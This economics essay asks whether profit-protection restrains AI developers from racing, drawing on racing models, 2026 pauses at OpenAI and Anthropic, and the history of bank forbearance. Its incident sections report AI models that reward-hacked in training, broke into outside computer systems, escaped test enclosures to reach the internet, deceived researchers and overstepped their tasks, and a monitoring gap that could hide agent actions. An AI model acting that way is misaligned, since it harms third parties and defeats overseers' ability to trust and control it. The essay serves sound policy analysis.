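In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that earn profits continuously, as a real franchise does. Each company's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Each can change its speed at any time, to anywhere between a complete pause and full speed. Safety research advances at a steady pace, more slowly than a company at full speed. When the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

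Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither company can gain by changing only its own behaviour. So can "pacing", in which both companies advance only as fast as safety does. Which of these is possible depends on how the risk compares with the extra growth in profit from going faster.

Suppose racing adds 10 percentage points to a company's yearly profit growth, compared with pacing, and a rival that races takes 5 points away. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is the same however far the more capable company is ahead of safety.

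| Yearly risk of disaster | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Yes | No |
| 5% to 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10% | No | Yes |

If both companies race, each gains 10 points of growth from its own racing and loses 5 from its rival's. When the yearly risk is below 5 percent, both are better off racing, so they have no reason to cooperate on pacing. Between 5 and 10 percent, both would be better off pacing. But a company that expects its rival to race will lose the 5 points either way and would give up another 10 by slowing down, so it races too. Above 10 percent, slowing for a while benefits a company that is level with safety, even if its rival never slows.

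Under the pacing strategy, a company that has moved ahead of both safety and its rival may pause until they catch up, giving up its lead. But if it is already far ahead of safety, it would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing even under this strategy. Companies that try to cooperate late may therefore be unable to do so.

Li Gan's model is very different from Fudenberg and Koh's, but in both the outcome depends on how closely profit is tied to being more capable than the rival, not on the overall size of the franchise. If every profit in Fudenberg and Koh's model were ten times larger, the boundaries in the table would stay at 5 and 10 percent.

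Patience can help, as it did for the banks in Hellmann and colleagues' model. Owners who care more about distant profits are more willing to pace if the risk grows as a company gets further ahead of safety, because the greatest danger then comes late in a race. Patience does not move the boundaries in the table, which assumes a constant risk.

Cooperation in the middle range depends on each company's threat to race forever if the other stops pacing. The threat works only if each can see what the other is doing, because a company that can hide its progress until it releases a model builds a lead before its rival can respond.

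Suppose the discount rate in the example is 15 percent a year and safety advances half as fast as a racing company. Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can survive at a 7 percent yearly risk if companies discover a breach within about 4.7 years, but at 5.5 percent they must discover it within about a year. When the risk is only slightly above the lower boundary, even a short delay in discovering a breach is enough to restart the race.

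Both models include only the companies' own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies could cooperate more easily if they also cared about harm to everyone else.

### Customers who pay for safety

Waiting could earn the developer money, rather than cost it money as assumed so far, if customers will pay more for a safer model. That would make w negative in the restraint condition. If making a model safer before release would add 1 percent to a $1,000 billion franchise, the developer in the first table would no longer break even by releasing early and would lose $10 billion on average.

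Tsoy explains where such a reward could come from. In Tsoy's model, the businesses that use a developer's AI bear the losses from its mistakes. For example, a travel agency's reputation suffers when its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. A safer AI makes fewer such mistakes, so the agency will pay more to use it. The developer therefore has a reason to invest in safety even if nobody ever blames the developer.

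The developer does not collect the full benefit because it must bargain over the price. Suppose better safety training would save each of three agencies $1 million, and the developer can collect half of that saving. It would earn $1.5 million from work worth $3 million to the agencies. If the training cost $2 million, the developer would not do it, even though the agencies would gladly have shared the cost.

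This mechanism gives some support to the idea that valuable developers are careful. Tsoy finds that a developer with more business customers or greater bargaining power, both of which make a developer valuable, generally invests more in safety.

But the mechanism covers only some of the risks. Tsoy includes errors such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, which more training data can reduce, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. Preventing harm to strangers again depends mostly on liability, since an agency has little other reason to pay for it.

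The main version of the model also has only one developer. With a rival, customers could choose the safer product, which would strengthen the incentive to improve safety, but they could also demand a lower price, which would leave the developer with less of the benefit. Developers in the model improve safety by spending money, not by waiting, so the model does not show whether customers would accept a later release. Some business customers may prefer an AI model that makes fewer mistakes to one that arrives three months sooner.

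### Can one developer slow down alone?

Anthropic's founders hoped that companies would compete to be safe. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. But he also warns that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom", and argues that companies must improve their models more slowly.

Li Gan cites Amodei's essay for the common industry objection that a developer may lose its commercial lead to a rival if it slows down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei describing regulation of every American frontier company as the most effective way to slow down, because it would include those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic would take only one of the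 essay's three steps on its own, giving independent evaluators the same access to its systems as employees. The other two steps, coordination among companies in democratic countries and agreements with authoritarian governments, depend on others.

The table uses Li Gan's model to test the claim that one developer cannot usefully slow down. B is again $100 billion and the prize is $300 billion. The risk figures are Li Gan's. The payoffs are approximate because they come from putting Li Gan's results back into the payoff formula. They include the discount for delay and the chance of catastrophe.

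| | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff of the developer that slows ($ billion) | Payoff of each rival ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 75% | 48 | 48 |
| One cuts capability research from 50% to 5% | 65% | 46 | 76 |
| One cuts it to 0.06% | 57% | 38 | 101 |
| All three follow a common rule at 0.06% | 6% | 159 | 159 |

In this model, a developer can slow down alone without losing much. If it cuts its capability research to 5 percent, it finishes more than a year after its rivals but loses less than a twentieth of its payoff. It is much less likely to win the prize, but everyone's better chance of survival almost makes up for that. Its rivals also slow down slightly. But most of the benefit goes to those rivals, and the chance of catastrophe remains very high.

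A developer that cuts its research almost to nothing loses about a fifth of its payoff and more than doubles its rivals' expected payoff. The cut achieves only 27 percent of the industry-wide reduction in risk that a common rule would.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether a company gains by slowing down alone depends on the level of danger. At low risk it does not. At moderate risk it gains only if its rival responds by slowing too, and at high risk it may gain whatever its rival does. Someone who believes both that the danger is extreme and that any company would lose by slowing down must therefore also believe that the rewards for speed are enormous.

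The evaluator access Anthropic promised fits this model well. Fudenberg and Koh argue that outside evaluators who track a company's internal progress would help sustain pacing, because they shorten how long a company can race secretly. This requires every competing company to have evaluators and rivals to learn what those evaluators find. According to Outlook India, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would adopt the same approach.

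Elon Musk, who also supported the essay, suggested that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, keeping them private could make cooperation harder, because the longer a company does so, the larger the lead it can build before a rival notices.

Critics suspect a simpler motive, which is to protect a lead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slowdown. A rule that delays everyone equally does preserve the leader's lead, but it also more than triples each developer's payoff in the table. A company that cared only about profit could therefore support such a rule, so its support does not show that it would slow down without one.

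The American Conservative goes further and argues that the rules Amodei wants would create a cartel, because new companies could not afford to comply. Neither model includes companies that might enter the market. Li Gan's results suggest that keeping them out could reduce the danger, since two racing developers create less risk than three, but the results exclude what customers would lose from having less choice.

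## What have developers done when caution cost them revenue?

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up time, computing power or sales for safety in 2026. Most of their pauses lasted days or weeks and came after their models had broken into other organisations' computers. The main exception came in April, when Anthropic decided to keep a powerful model off general sale, about three months before either company disclosed a break-in.

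### What each explanation predicts

If franchise value restrains developers, they should hold back risky models before anything goes wrong, and the companies with the most to lose should be the most cautious. If competition matters more, developers should become cautious after an incident, relax soon afterward, and set caution aside when a rival has a new product.

Timing is a weak test because an incident also changes what managers believe about the risk. In the earlier example, the owners hold back once the chance of a fatal accident exceeds 2 percent. Managers who put that chance at 1 percent will release the model. If an incident then convinces them that the chance is 3 percent, they will stop, even though they valued the franchise just as much before. Caution that begins only after an incident therefore fits both explanations, while costly caution before any incident is harder to explain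 by competition alone.

The prediction that companies with more to lose will be more cautious is almost impossible to check, because investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at similar amounts, and Google and Meta are worth more but earn most of their money from advertising.

| When in 2026 | Developer | What it held back | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Some near-term revenue |
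| April to early summer | Anthropic | Most new product features | The usual work of about 150 product engineers |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of new models, including its largest planned run | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and riskier training | Up to several weeks |
| By mid-September | Meta | A Muse model | A delay of unknown length |
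| September | OpenAI | The most advanced cyber features of GPT-6 Astra | Wider sales of those features at launch |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Late September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | An upgrade planned for October |

### What Anthropic did before the incidents

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The news outlet Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

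This is close to what the restraint condition with a rival predicts, since a developer with a long lead loses less by waiting than one that is level with its rivals. Anthropic kept open the possibility of pausing when it has a long lead, but gave up its promise to pause when it is level with its rivals. The change is good evidence that competition affects even a company that has built its reputation on safety.

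Two months later Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* describes how Anthropic gave access to a handful of companies that run critical infrastructure and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems before criminals had similar tools. In its share prospectus, Anthropic says the limited release could mean giving up near-term revenue, according to NDTV Profit.

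The people most at risk from Mythos were strangers with insecure computers. Customers had little reason to pay Anthropic to protect those strangers, so the decision was not just a way to sell a better product. Anthropic might still have feared for its franchise, because a major attack traced to Mythos could have brought lawsuits and new laws. It may also have believed it was far enough ahead to wait.

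Just Security also mentions reports that, despite the restriction, unauthorised users had gained access to the model within weeks. By the end of August, Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that block prohibited cyber work, while giving some partners access to Claude Mythos 5, which runs without those safeguards. This loses less revenue than withholding a model altogether, because ordinary customers can still pay for most of what it does.

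*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes other sacrifices the company made that spring. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was earning rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April, it stopped all changes to its main training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, for about a month. It found faults in more than 10 percent of the environments and repaired those before using them again.

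Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 presented the move as a response to the summer's incidents (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). But Anthropic dates the effort to early April and says most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. The timing matters because a company that stops building new features three months before an incident is behaving as the franchise value theory predicts.

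Some of this work protected Anthropic as much as the public. The company had concluded that well-resourced attackers would want to steal Mythos, and a thief could use the model to compete with Anthropic or commit crimes. Companies have more reason to pay to protect their most valuable asset than to pay for precautions that only protect other people.

The effort also missed the danger that materialised. Anthropic acknowledges that it had given too little attention to evaluations, especially those that outside organisations ran on its models. In a later assessment, it added that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The owners could not weigh a risk that their tests had failed to reveal, however much they had to lose.

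### What changed after July

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another, involving Mythos 5, on 4 August.

Both companies then slowed down. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments and outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

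OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Unlike the cost of a two-week pause, some of this cost is permanent and grows with the business. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, so every $10 billion of such work would need roughly $2 billion of monitoring.

OpenAI also slowed work on GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the July break-in. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to hold back development until it had the right safeguards. This looks like caution before an accident, but the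 July break-in may have made managers take the test results more seriously.

The delay seems to have improved safety somewhat. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test the company built to draw models into attacking surrounding computer systems instead of solving a hard task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such attacks in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra was safe enough to release, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber features.

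On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause it had its own agents attack its defences, and ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their enclosures and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before resuming. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI also barred internet access during training.

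OpenAI lost research time during these pauses but little immediate revenue. 北京商报 reports that ChatGPT and the paid service for software developers kept running in September. OpenAI also released two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, during the 11 days. In a newsletter about the August pause, OpenAI also announced that it would start selling ChatGPT advertising in 31 more European markets the following week.

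A rough calculation suggests that the sacrifice was small. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter was about $10 billion, or $110 million a day. If the two pauses had stopped every sale for 25 days, the company would have lost about $2.7 billion, roughly 0.2 percent of its $1.25 trillion value. Its owners would gain from accepting that loss if doing so reduced the chance of ruin by a little more than 0.2 percentage points. This estimate greatly overstates lost sales, but it leaves out any market position lost to rivals. If the delay let rivals take just 1 percent of OpenAI's value, the company would lose another $12.5 billion.

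### Shelving one model and releasing the next

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company cancelled the model after it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within its authorised scope.

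Cancelling the release cost OpenAI only what customers would have paid for the improvement, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. Businesses that let an AI agent use their accounts do not want one that ignores instructions, so holding the model back may have protected OpenAI's reputation with the customers it most wanted to keep. In terms of the restraint condition, waiting may even have increased franchise value.

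OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI advertised the model as better than Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. The release date is consistent with caution giving way to competition, but also with a company wanting to sell a repaired model as soon as possible. Results for the scrapped and released versions on the same safety tests would be better evidence.

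Meta is a useful comparison because its advertising business would probably survive the loss of its AI business. In August, PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. But by mid-September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was citing the company's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Meta therefore held back at least once, even though it had a smaller share of its value at stake. Without knowing how long the delay lasted or what it cost, we cannot say whether Meta was less cautious than its rivals.

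### Did the incidents cost the developers anything?

OpenAI's revenue kept growing after the Hugging Face break-in. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports that it was about 50 percent higher in the third quarter than in the second, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $6.7 billion.

| OpenAI | Before the break-in | After the break-in |
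|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | About $6.7 billion (April to June) | About $10 billion (July to September) |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion (April to June) | $10.9 billion (July to September) |
| Valuation by investors | $852 billion (March) | $1,250 billion (November) |

The losses exclude stock-based pay, which came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter. The November valuation comes from unnamed people who spoke to CNBC and Bloomberg, and the revenue and losses are unaudited.

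OpenAI did not lose enough customers to stop its growth, though some may have left, and revenue might have grown faster without the break-in. ChatGPT's paying users rose to about 100 million, but most had no connection with Hugging Face. Trout's distinction between customers and strangers suggests that people may keep buying a product that has harmed somebody else.

OpenAI lowered its fundraising goals. It cut its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to unnamed people involved in the talks who were cited in *OpenAI shifts valuation to $1.25 trillion as funding talks near final stage* (Ghaffary and Torrence, 2026). The company had hoped to raise at least $30 billion. It had received about $11 billion by 6 November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), and Interfax-Ukraine later put the amount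 at $15 billion.

The incidents are probably not the main reason for the smaller round, because investors already knew about the break-in, both pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra when the press reported the $1.4 trillion target at the end of September. Nairametrics attributes the smaller round to growing doubts about the enormous sums companies are spending on AI infrastructure. Technology shares had also fallen in the week when OpenAI's new target became public.

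OpenAI's postponed stock market listing might be a larger cost. The company attributed the delay to its focus on safety. If that was the real reason, OpenAI lost a chance to raise money from the public in 2026 because of the incidents. But a company might also give that reason when it expects a poor price for its shares.

Investors seem to have tolerated the incidents at Anthropic too. NDTV Profit reports that by the fourth day of the company's presentations to investors, it had received orders for about six times as many shares as it was offering. Its growth had slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to the quality of its products. He says customers disliked several of its Opus models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Fable had problems with data retention. Demand may also be weaker in the summer. If he is right, customers punished Anthropic for falling behind,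 which gives it a reason to hurry.

Share prices could in principle show how much investors think an incident costs a company. Economists estimate this with an *event study*, which compares a share's movement on the day of the news with the movement expected from the market that day. In the earlier example of a $4 trillion company with a $500 billion AI business, an incident that destroyed 5 percent of that business would cost the company $25 billion. Its shares would fall by only about 0.6 percent, which is hard to tell from an ordinary day's movement. Anthropic's value depends much more directly on AI, but its July disclosure came before its shares traded publicly. Its share price then swung so widely in the first week of trading that only a very large effect would have stood out.

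Alphabet, which owns Google, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day in February 2023, after an advertisement showed its Bard chatbot making a mistake about a space telescope. The mistake harmed nobody. Investors were worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which was adding OpenAI's technology to its search engine. A fall like this can make managers more careful about demonstrations, but they also learn from it that investors care a great deal about which company is ahead.

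The mild reaction to the 2026 incidents could weaken restraint. In the example with a $20 billion gain and a $1,000 billion franchise, owners who learn that an accident destroys only 1 percent of the franchise, or $10 billion, would release the model even if an accident were certain. But the incidents may also have convinced managers that something much worse could happen, which would strengthen their restraint.

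### Other reasons to hold back

Fear of regulators could explain some of this caution. Just Security points out that no American regulator could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos, so regulators did not force its decision about the model. Laws in California and New York require developers to disclose information but do not let regulators halt a release. Anthropic could still have wanted to avoid provoking stricter laws. By August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described greater outside scrutiny of all the leading developers, and a government order suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 that year.

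Legal exposure is a better explanation for the pauses than for the caution over Mythos. Breaking into a computer can lead to lawsuits or prosecution, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company that learned of this and changed nothing would look careless in court. A developer's responsibility is less clear when a criminal misuses a model it sold lawfully, which was the main danger with Mythos.

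Employees also have some power. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned investors that staff who joined for its safety mission could lose trust in management. Many of them had signed a letter calling for developers to coordinate their pace. Skilled employees are hard to replace, so losing them would reduce the company's future profits. Pressure from staff therefore works partly through franchise value, even when the employees do not care about the share price.

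Managers may simply believe in their stated missions. Altman presented the August pause as fulfilling a commitment to intervene when models advance faster than safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Anthropic's founders have enough votes to accept lower profits. But Anthropic has made a general slowdown conditional on what its rivals do, and Mowshowitz thinks its prospectus played down its willingness to pay for safety, perhaps because the document was written for investors.

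Caution can cost a developer less when computing power is scarce. Suppose a chip earns $10 an hour running a new model and $8 running an existing one. If the developer has no spare chips, withholding the new model costs it only $2 an hour per chip, because the same chip can serve other customers. In the third quarter, Anthropic was so short of capacity that it rented $5 billion of it at short notice. If it was similarly short in April, a wide release of Mythos would have taken chips from models already earning money.

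A handful of self-reported cases are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Several of the explanations predict the same pause, and managers may have had more than one reason for it. The cases are also a biased sample, because companies can publicise the models they hold back without disclosing the doubts they overruled when releasing others.

Outside reviewers can correct some of this bias. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products, but as of 22 October they had not verified the repairs.

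## When did leaving a troubled bank open pay off?

Leaving a troubled bank open has paid off when its losses were limited and caused by outside events, and when regulators kept it from taking new risks while it recovered. Delaying closure has usually been expensive when the bank was already insolvent and free to keep growing.

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause in 2026. Once a bank's capital runs low, regulators, rather than the bank, decide whether to close it or let it stay open (forbearance), so banking has a long record of these decisions.

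### What closing a bank does

When American regulators close a bank, they usually appoint the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. The receiver takes over the bank, sells what it can and pays claims in a fixed order. Shareholders come last and usually get nothing.

On 25 September 2008, regulators closed Washington Mutual, which had about $300 billion of assets, and the FDIC sold its banking business to JPMorgan Chase for $1.9 billion. The branches opened the next morning under the new owner. Neither the depositors nor the insurance fund lost money, but the shareholders lost almost everything. In the restraint condition, L was close to 1 for the owners even though most of the business survived.

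Closing a troubled bank works only if somebody can buy it. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) assumes that other banks can run a failed bank's business better than outside investors can. When one bank fails, a healthy competitor buys it and little value is lost. But the surviving banks cannot afford to buy every failed bank when many fail together, so the regulator must sell some to less capable owners or rescue them. Closing a bank therefore costs society much more in a general crisis than in normal times.

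### When a promise of rescue makes a bank safer

A bank that expects the next recession to ruin it no matter how careful it is has less future profit to protect. Levy Yeyati and Cordella (1999), in *Bank Bailouts*, argue that a central bank can restore some of that value by committing in advance to rescue banks after a shock to the whole economy. They find that the restored value reduces risk-taking (the "value effect") by more than the promise of rescue increases it.

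In the earlier example, a prudent bank earned $10 million a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, it was worth $100 million and refused a $6 million gamble that had a one-in-ten chance of ruining it. Suppose a severe recession also strikes one year in ten and ruins even a prudent bank.

| Regulator's policy | Value of a prudent bank ($ million) | Expected loss from gambling ($ million) | Does the bank gamble? |
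|---|---|---|---|
| Never rescue | 53 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Rescue only in a recession | 100 | 8.1 | No |
| Rescue after any failure | 100 | 0 | Yes |

A policy of rescuing banks in a recession nearly doubles their franchise value, but owners still lose the franchise if they gamble and fail in an ordinary year. Under the last policy, the franchise is worth just as much, but the owners can never lose it. Taxpayers pay for the rescues under both policies.

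The result depends on whether the regulator can tell bad luck from bad management, and on how much banks are allowed to borrow. In a model by Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, banks that can choose how much to borrow always respond to a public guarantee by borrowing more and taking more risk.

A bank also has less reason to be careful when other banks' failures, which it can't control, could bring it down. *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* (Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski, 2014) shows that a rescue that protects banks from this danger can make them more careful. The effect matters most when the danger from other banks is high and the owners gain little from being rescued.

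### Was the disaster likely beforehand?

*Forbearance and prompt corrective action* (Kocherlakota and Shim, 2005) considers loans secured by property, such as a restaurant owner's house. If house prices collapse, the owner has less reason to repay, so the bank is in trouble even though the restaurant may be as good a business as before.

Suppose a bank has lent $100 million of its depositors' money to projects that will eventually be worth $150 million. If house prices hold up, the bank can collect up to $150 million, because the borrowers would rather pay than lose their homes. If prices collapse, it collects nothing. Taxpayers, who insure the deposits, can charge up to $50 million if prices hold up and must pay $100 million if they collapse. If taxpayers charge the full $50 million, they break even when the chance of a collapse is one in three.

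When a collapse is less likely than that, the premiums cover the rescues and the regulator can let every project finish. When it is more likely, the insurance loses money unless the regulator liquidates some projects after a collapse. The regulator should liquidate as rarely and as late as possible if the chance is only slightly too high, but act at once if it is much too high.

So two regulators could face identical losses and be right to act differently, because only one of the disasters was a surprise. This fits poorly with the usual advice to look only at the bank's present condition.

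Kocherlakota and Shim leave out the possibility that bankers caused the trouble. They report that prompt action is better in an earlier model by Shim, in which a banker secretly chooses how hard to work. The best policy in that model is either to close a failing bank with some probability, so that the banker cannot count on a rescue, or to close part of it.

Kocherlakota and Shim suggest that Japanese regulators may have been right to avoid closing banks after property prices fell in the early 1990s. But their model assumes that every project is worth finishing, and many of the projects Japanese banks had funded were not. Money and Banking's *Bank Capital and Monetary Policy* describes how forbearance delayed the rebuilding of Japanese banks' capital for more than a decade, while banks used sham restructurings to keep lending to insolvent borrowers. Banks did this partly because they hoped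 for a recovery or a government rescue, so waiting added to the original losses.

### Closures that frighten other banks' customers

Closing one bank can also hurt banks that have no connection with it. Depositors cannot easily judge a bank, so they rely on the regulator to keep bad banks out. *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* (Morrison and White, 2013) points out that a closure reveals that the regulator approved a bad bank. Depositors may then withdraw money from other banks that the same regulator approved.

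In one model of bank regulation, a regulator can sometimes do better by secretly keeping a weak bank open than by closing it. This wastes money on a bad bank but prevents a panic that would close good ones. Keeping the bank open makes sense only for a regulator with a middling reputation. A highly trusted regulator can close the bank without causing a panic, and an incompetent one supervises a banking system that is not worth saving.

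Morrison and White use their theory to explain what happened in Britain during the financial crisis. In September 2007, customers rushed to withdraw their money from Northern Rock after the Bank of England announced emergency support for it. HBOS and RBS later received secret support and suffered no such run. The comparison is suggestive, but the banks differed in many other ways, including how they raised money.

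Secrecy also has a drawback, because people who suspect that regulators hide failures will be less willing to deposit money in the first place. Morrison and White therefore conclude that a regulator with a weak reputation should have little discretion and be required to disclose its lending. They assume that the regulator wants what is best for society, so their analysis may understate the risks of secrecy.

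### Why owners may not believe the threat

A regulator may sincerely threaten to close any bank that gambles and fails, then change its mind when one does. Suppose closing the failed bank would cost the public $500 million because nobody wants to buy it, while letting it run for another year would cost $300 million on average. A regulator that considers only the costs from that day onward will leave the bank open. If the owners expect this, the threat won't deter them from gambling in the first place.

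Economists call this *time inconsistency*. Mailath and Mester (1994) analyse it for a single bank in *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure*. Acharya and Yorulmazer extend the analysis to several banks, a setting in which owners can make their own rescue more likely.

In an example with two industries, each has a disaster one year in ten, independently of the other. A bank fails when the industry it lends to has a disaster. Two banks that lend to different industries fail together one year in a hundred. If they lend to the same industry, each still fails one year in ten, but they always fail together. The regulator then rescues them because no healthy bank is left to buy them.

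A recession is outside any one bank's control, but a bank can choose how badly a recession would hurt it. If it expects a rescue whenever its competitors fail, it has a reason to take the same risks as they do, which undermines the promise to rescue banks only after bad luck.

Acharya and Yorulmazer find that small banks have more reason than large ones to invest in the same things as other banks. A large bank that survives can buy a failed small bank cheaply, so it gains from investing differently. A small bank usually cannot afford to buy a large one. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite Jain and Gupta's study of American bank lending to poorer countries before the 1982 debt crisis, which found that regional banks followed the decisions of 24 large banks.

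The regulator could discourage this by taking most of the owners' shares in return for a rescue. But owners left with only a small stake have little reason to run the bank well, which limits how much the regulator can take. Closing the bank avoids this problem when there is a capable buyer, because the buyer has a full stake in the bank's future.

Regulators also have their own interests. Boot and Thakor (1993) model a regulator that delays closing a bank because the closure would reveal poor supervision. In Morrison and White's model, the regulator also protects its reputation, but to prevent a panic rather than to help its own career. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) list further reasons for delay, including elections and a shortage of supervisors.

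### The savings and loan crisis

American regulators left hundreds of insolvent thrifts open during the 1980s. Thrifts had made long-term mortgages at fixed rates, so they lost money when the interest rates they had to pay depositors rose sharply at the end of the 1970s. Governments responded by letting them make riskier kinds of loans. Regulators also lowered capital requirements and allowed accounting methods that made capital look larger.

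Curry and Shibut report in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* that at the end of 1986, 441 thrifts with $113 billion of assets were insolvent even on their own books. Another 533 had tangible capital of 2 percent of assets or less. Regulators closed or sold only 54 thrifts that year and 48 the next.

Regulators could not afford to do much more, and a threat to close thrifts is not credible when the regulator cannot pay for the closures. The thrifts' insurance fund began 1986 with $4.6 billion and ended it with a deficit of $6.3 billion. If closing the 441 insolvent thrifts had cost even a tenth of their assets, the fund would have needed another $11 billion. In 1987 Congress arranged for the fund to borrow money, but this had raised only $8.2 billion by August 1989.

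According to *Closing Troubled Financial Institutions* (1990), government auditors calculated that the fund had a $75 billion deficit by the end of 1988. Some of the increase in the deficit came from recognizing existing losses that thrifts had hidden or examiners had not looked for. But the Texas evidence shows some thrifts were also taking new risks during this period.

Edward Kane, an economist who studied the crisis, called insolvent thrifts that stayed open "zombies". They survived because deposit insurance let them keep borrowing, and they offered high interest rates to attract money. Healthy thrifts had to match those rates, which reduced their profits and therefore their franchise value, so forbearance can make well-run firms less careful too.

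Congress finally provided large sums in August 1989. By the end of 1995, regulators had dealt with 1,043 failed thrifts with $519 billion in assets.

| Who paid | Cost ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | 123.8 | 81% |
| The thrift industry | 29.1 | 19% |
| Total | 152.9 | 100% |

The thrift crisis cost a total of about 29 cents for every dollar of the failed thrifts' assets. Only part of that came from delay, because the losses from high interest rates would have occurred even if regulators had acted at once. Curry and Shibut list the failure to close insolvent thrifts in time as one of ten causes, along with changes in the tax law and regional recessions.

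*Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* tries to isolate the effect of forbearance by comparing states with more of it to states with less. States might have received more forbearance because they were struggling, which would distort a simple comparison, so the study uses the spread of one type of bank charter in the 1800s to predict forbearance in the 1980s. States with more forbearance had more lending and property activity at first, but larger falls in property, credit and output after forbearance ended in 1989.

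The study estimates that stricter regulation could have prevented the recession of 1990–1991. This is a bold conclusion to draw from differences between states, and it holds only if the old charters affected the later economy through forbearance alone. The pattern of an early benefit followed by a larger loss is more convincing than the exact size of the effect. The pattern also helps explain why delay appeals to officials, who may have left office before the larger loss arrives.

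### Delay when many banks are weak

The thrift regulators' behaviour was not unusual. In *Too Many to Fail?*, Brown and Dinç (2011) studied bank failures in 21 emerging markets during the 1990s and found that governments were less likely to close or take over a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was weak. This held after they controlled for the state of the economy and the possibility that some banks were too big to fail.

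The finding shows that bank owners could reasonably expect leniency in a bad year. The threat of closure is therefore least believable in a general crisis, when many firms are close to ruin and the temptation to gamble is strongest. The delays were not necessarily mistakes, since closing a bank costs more when few healthy buyers remain.

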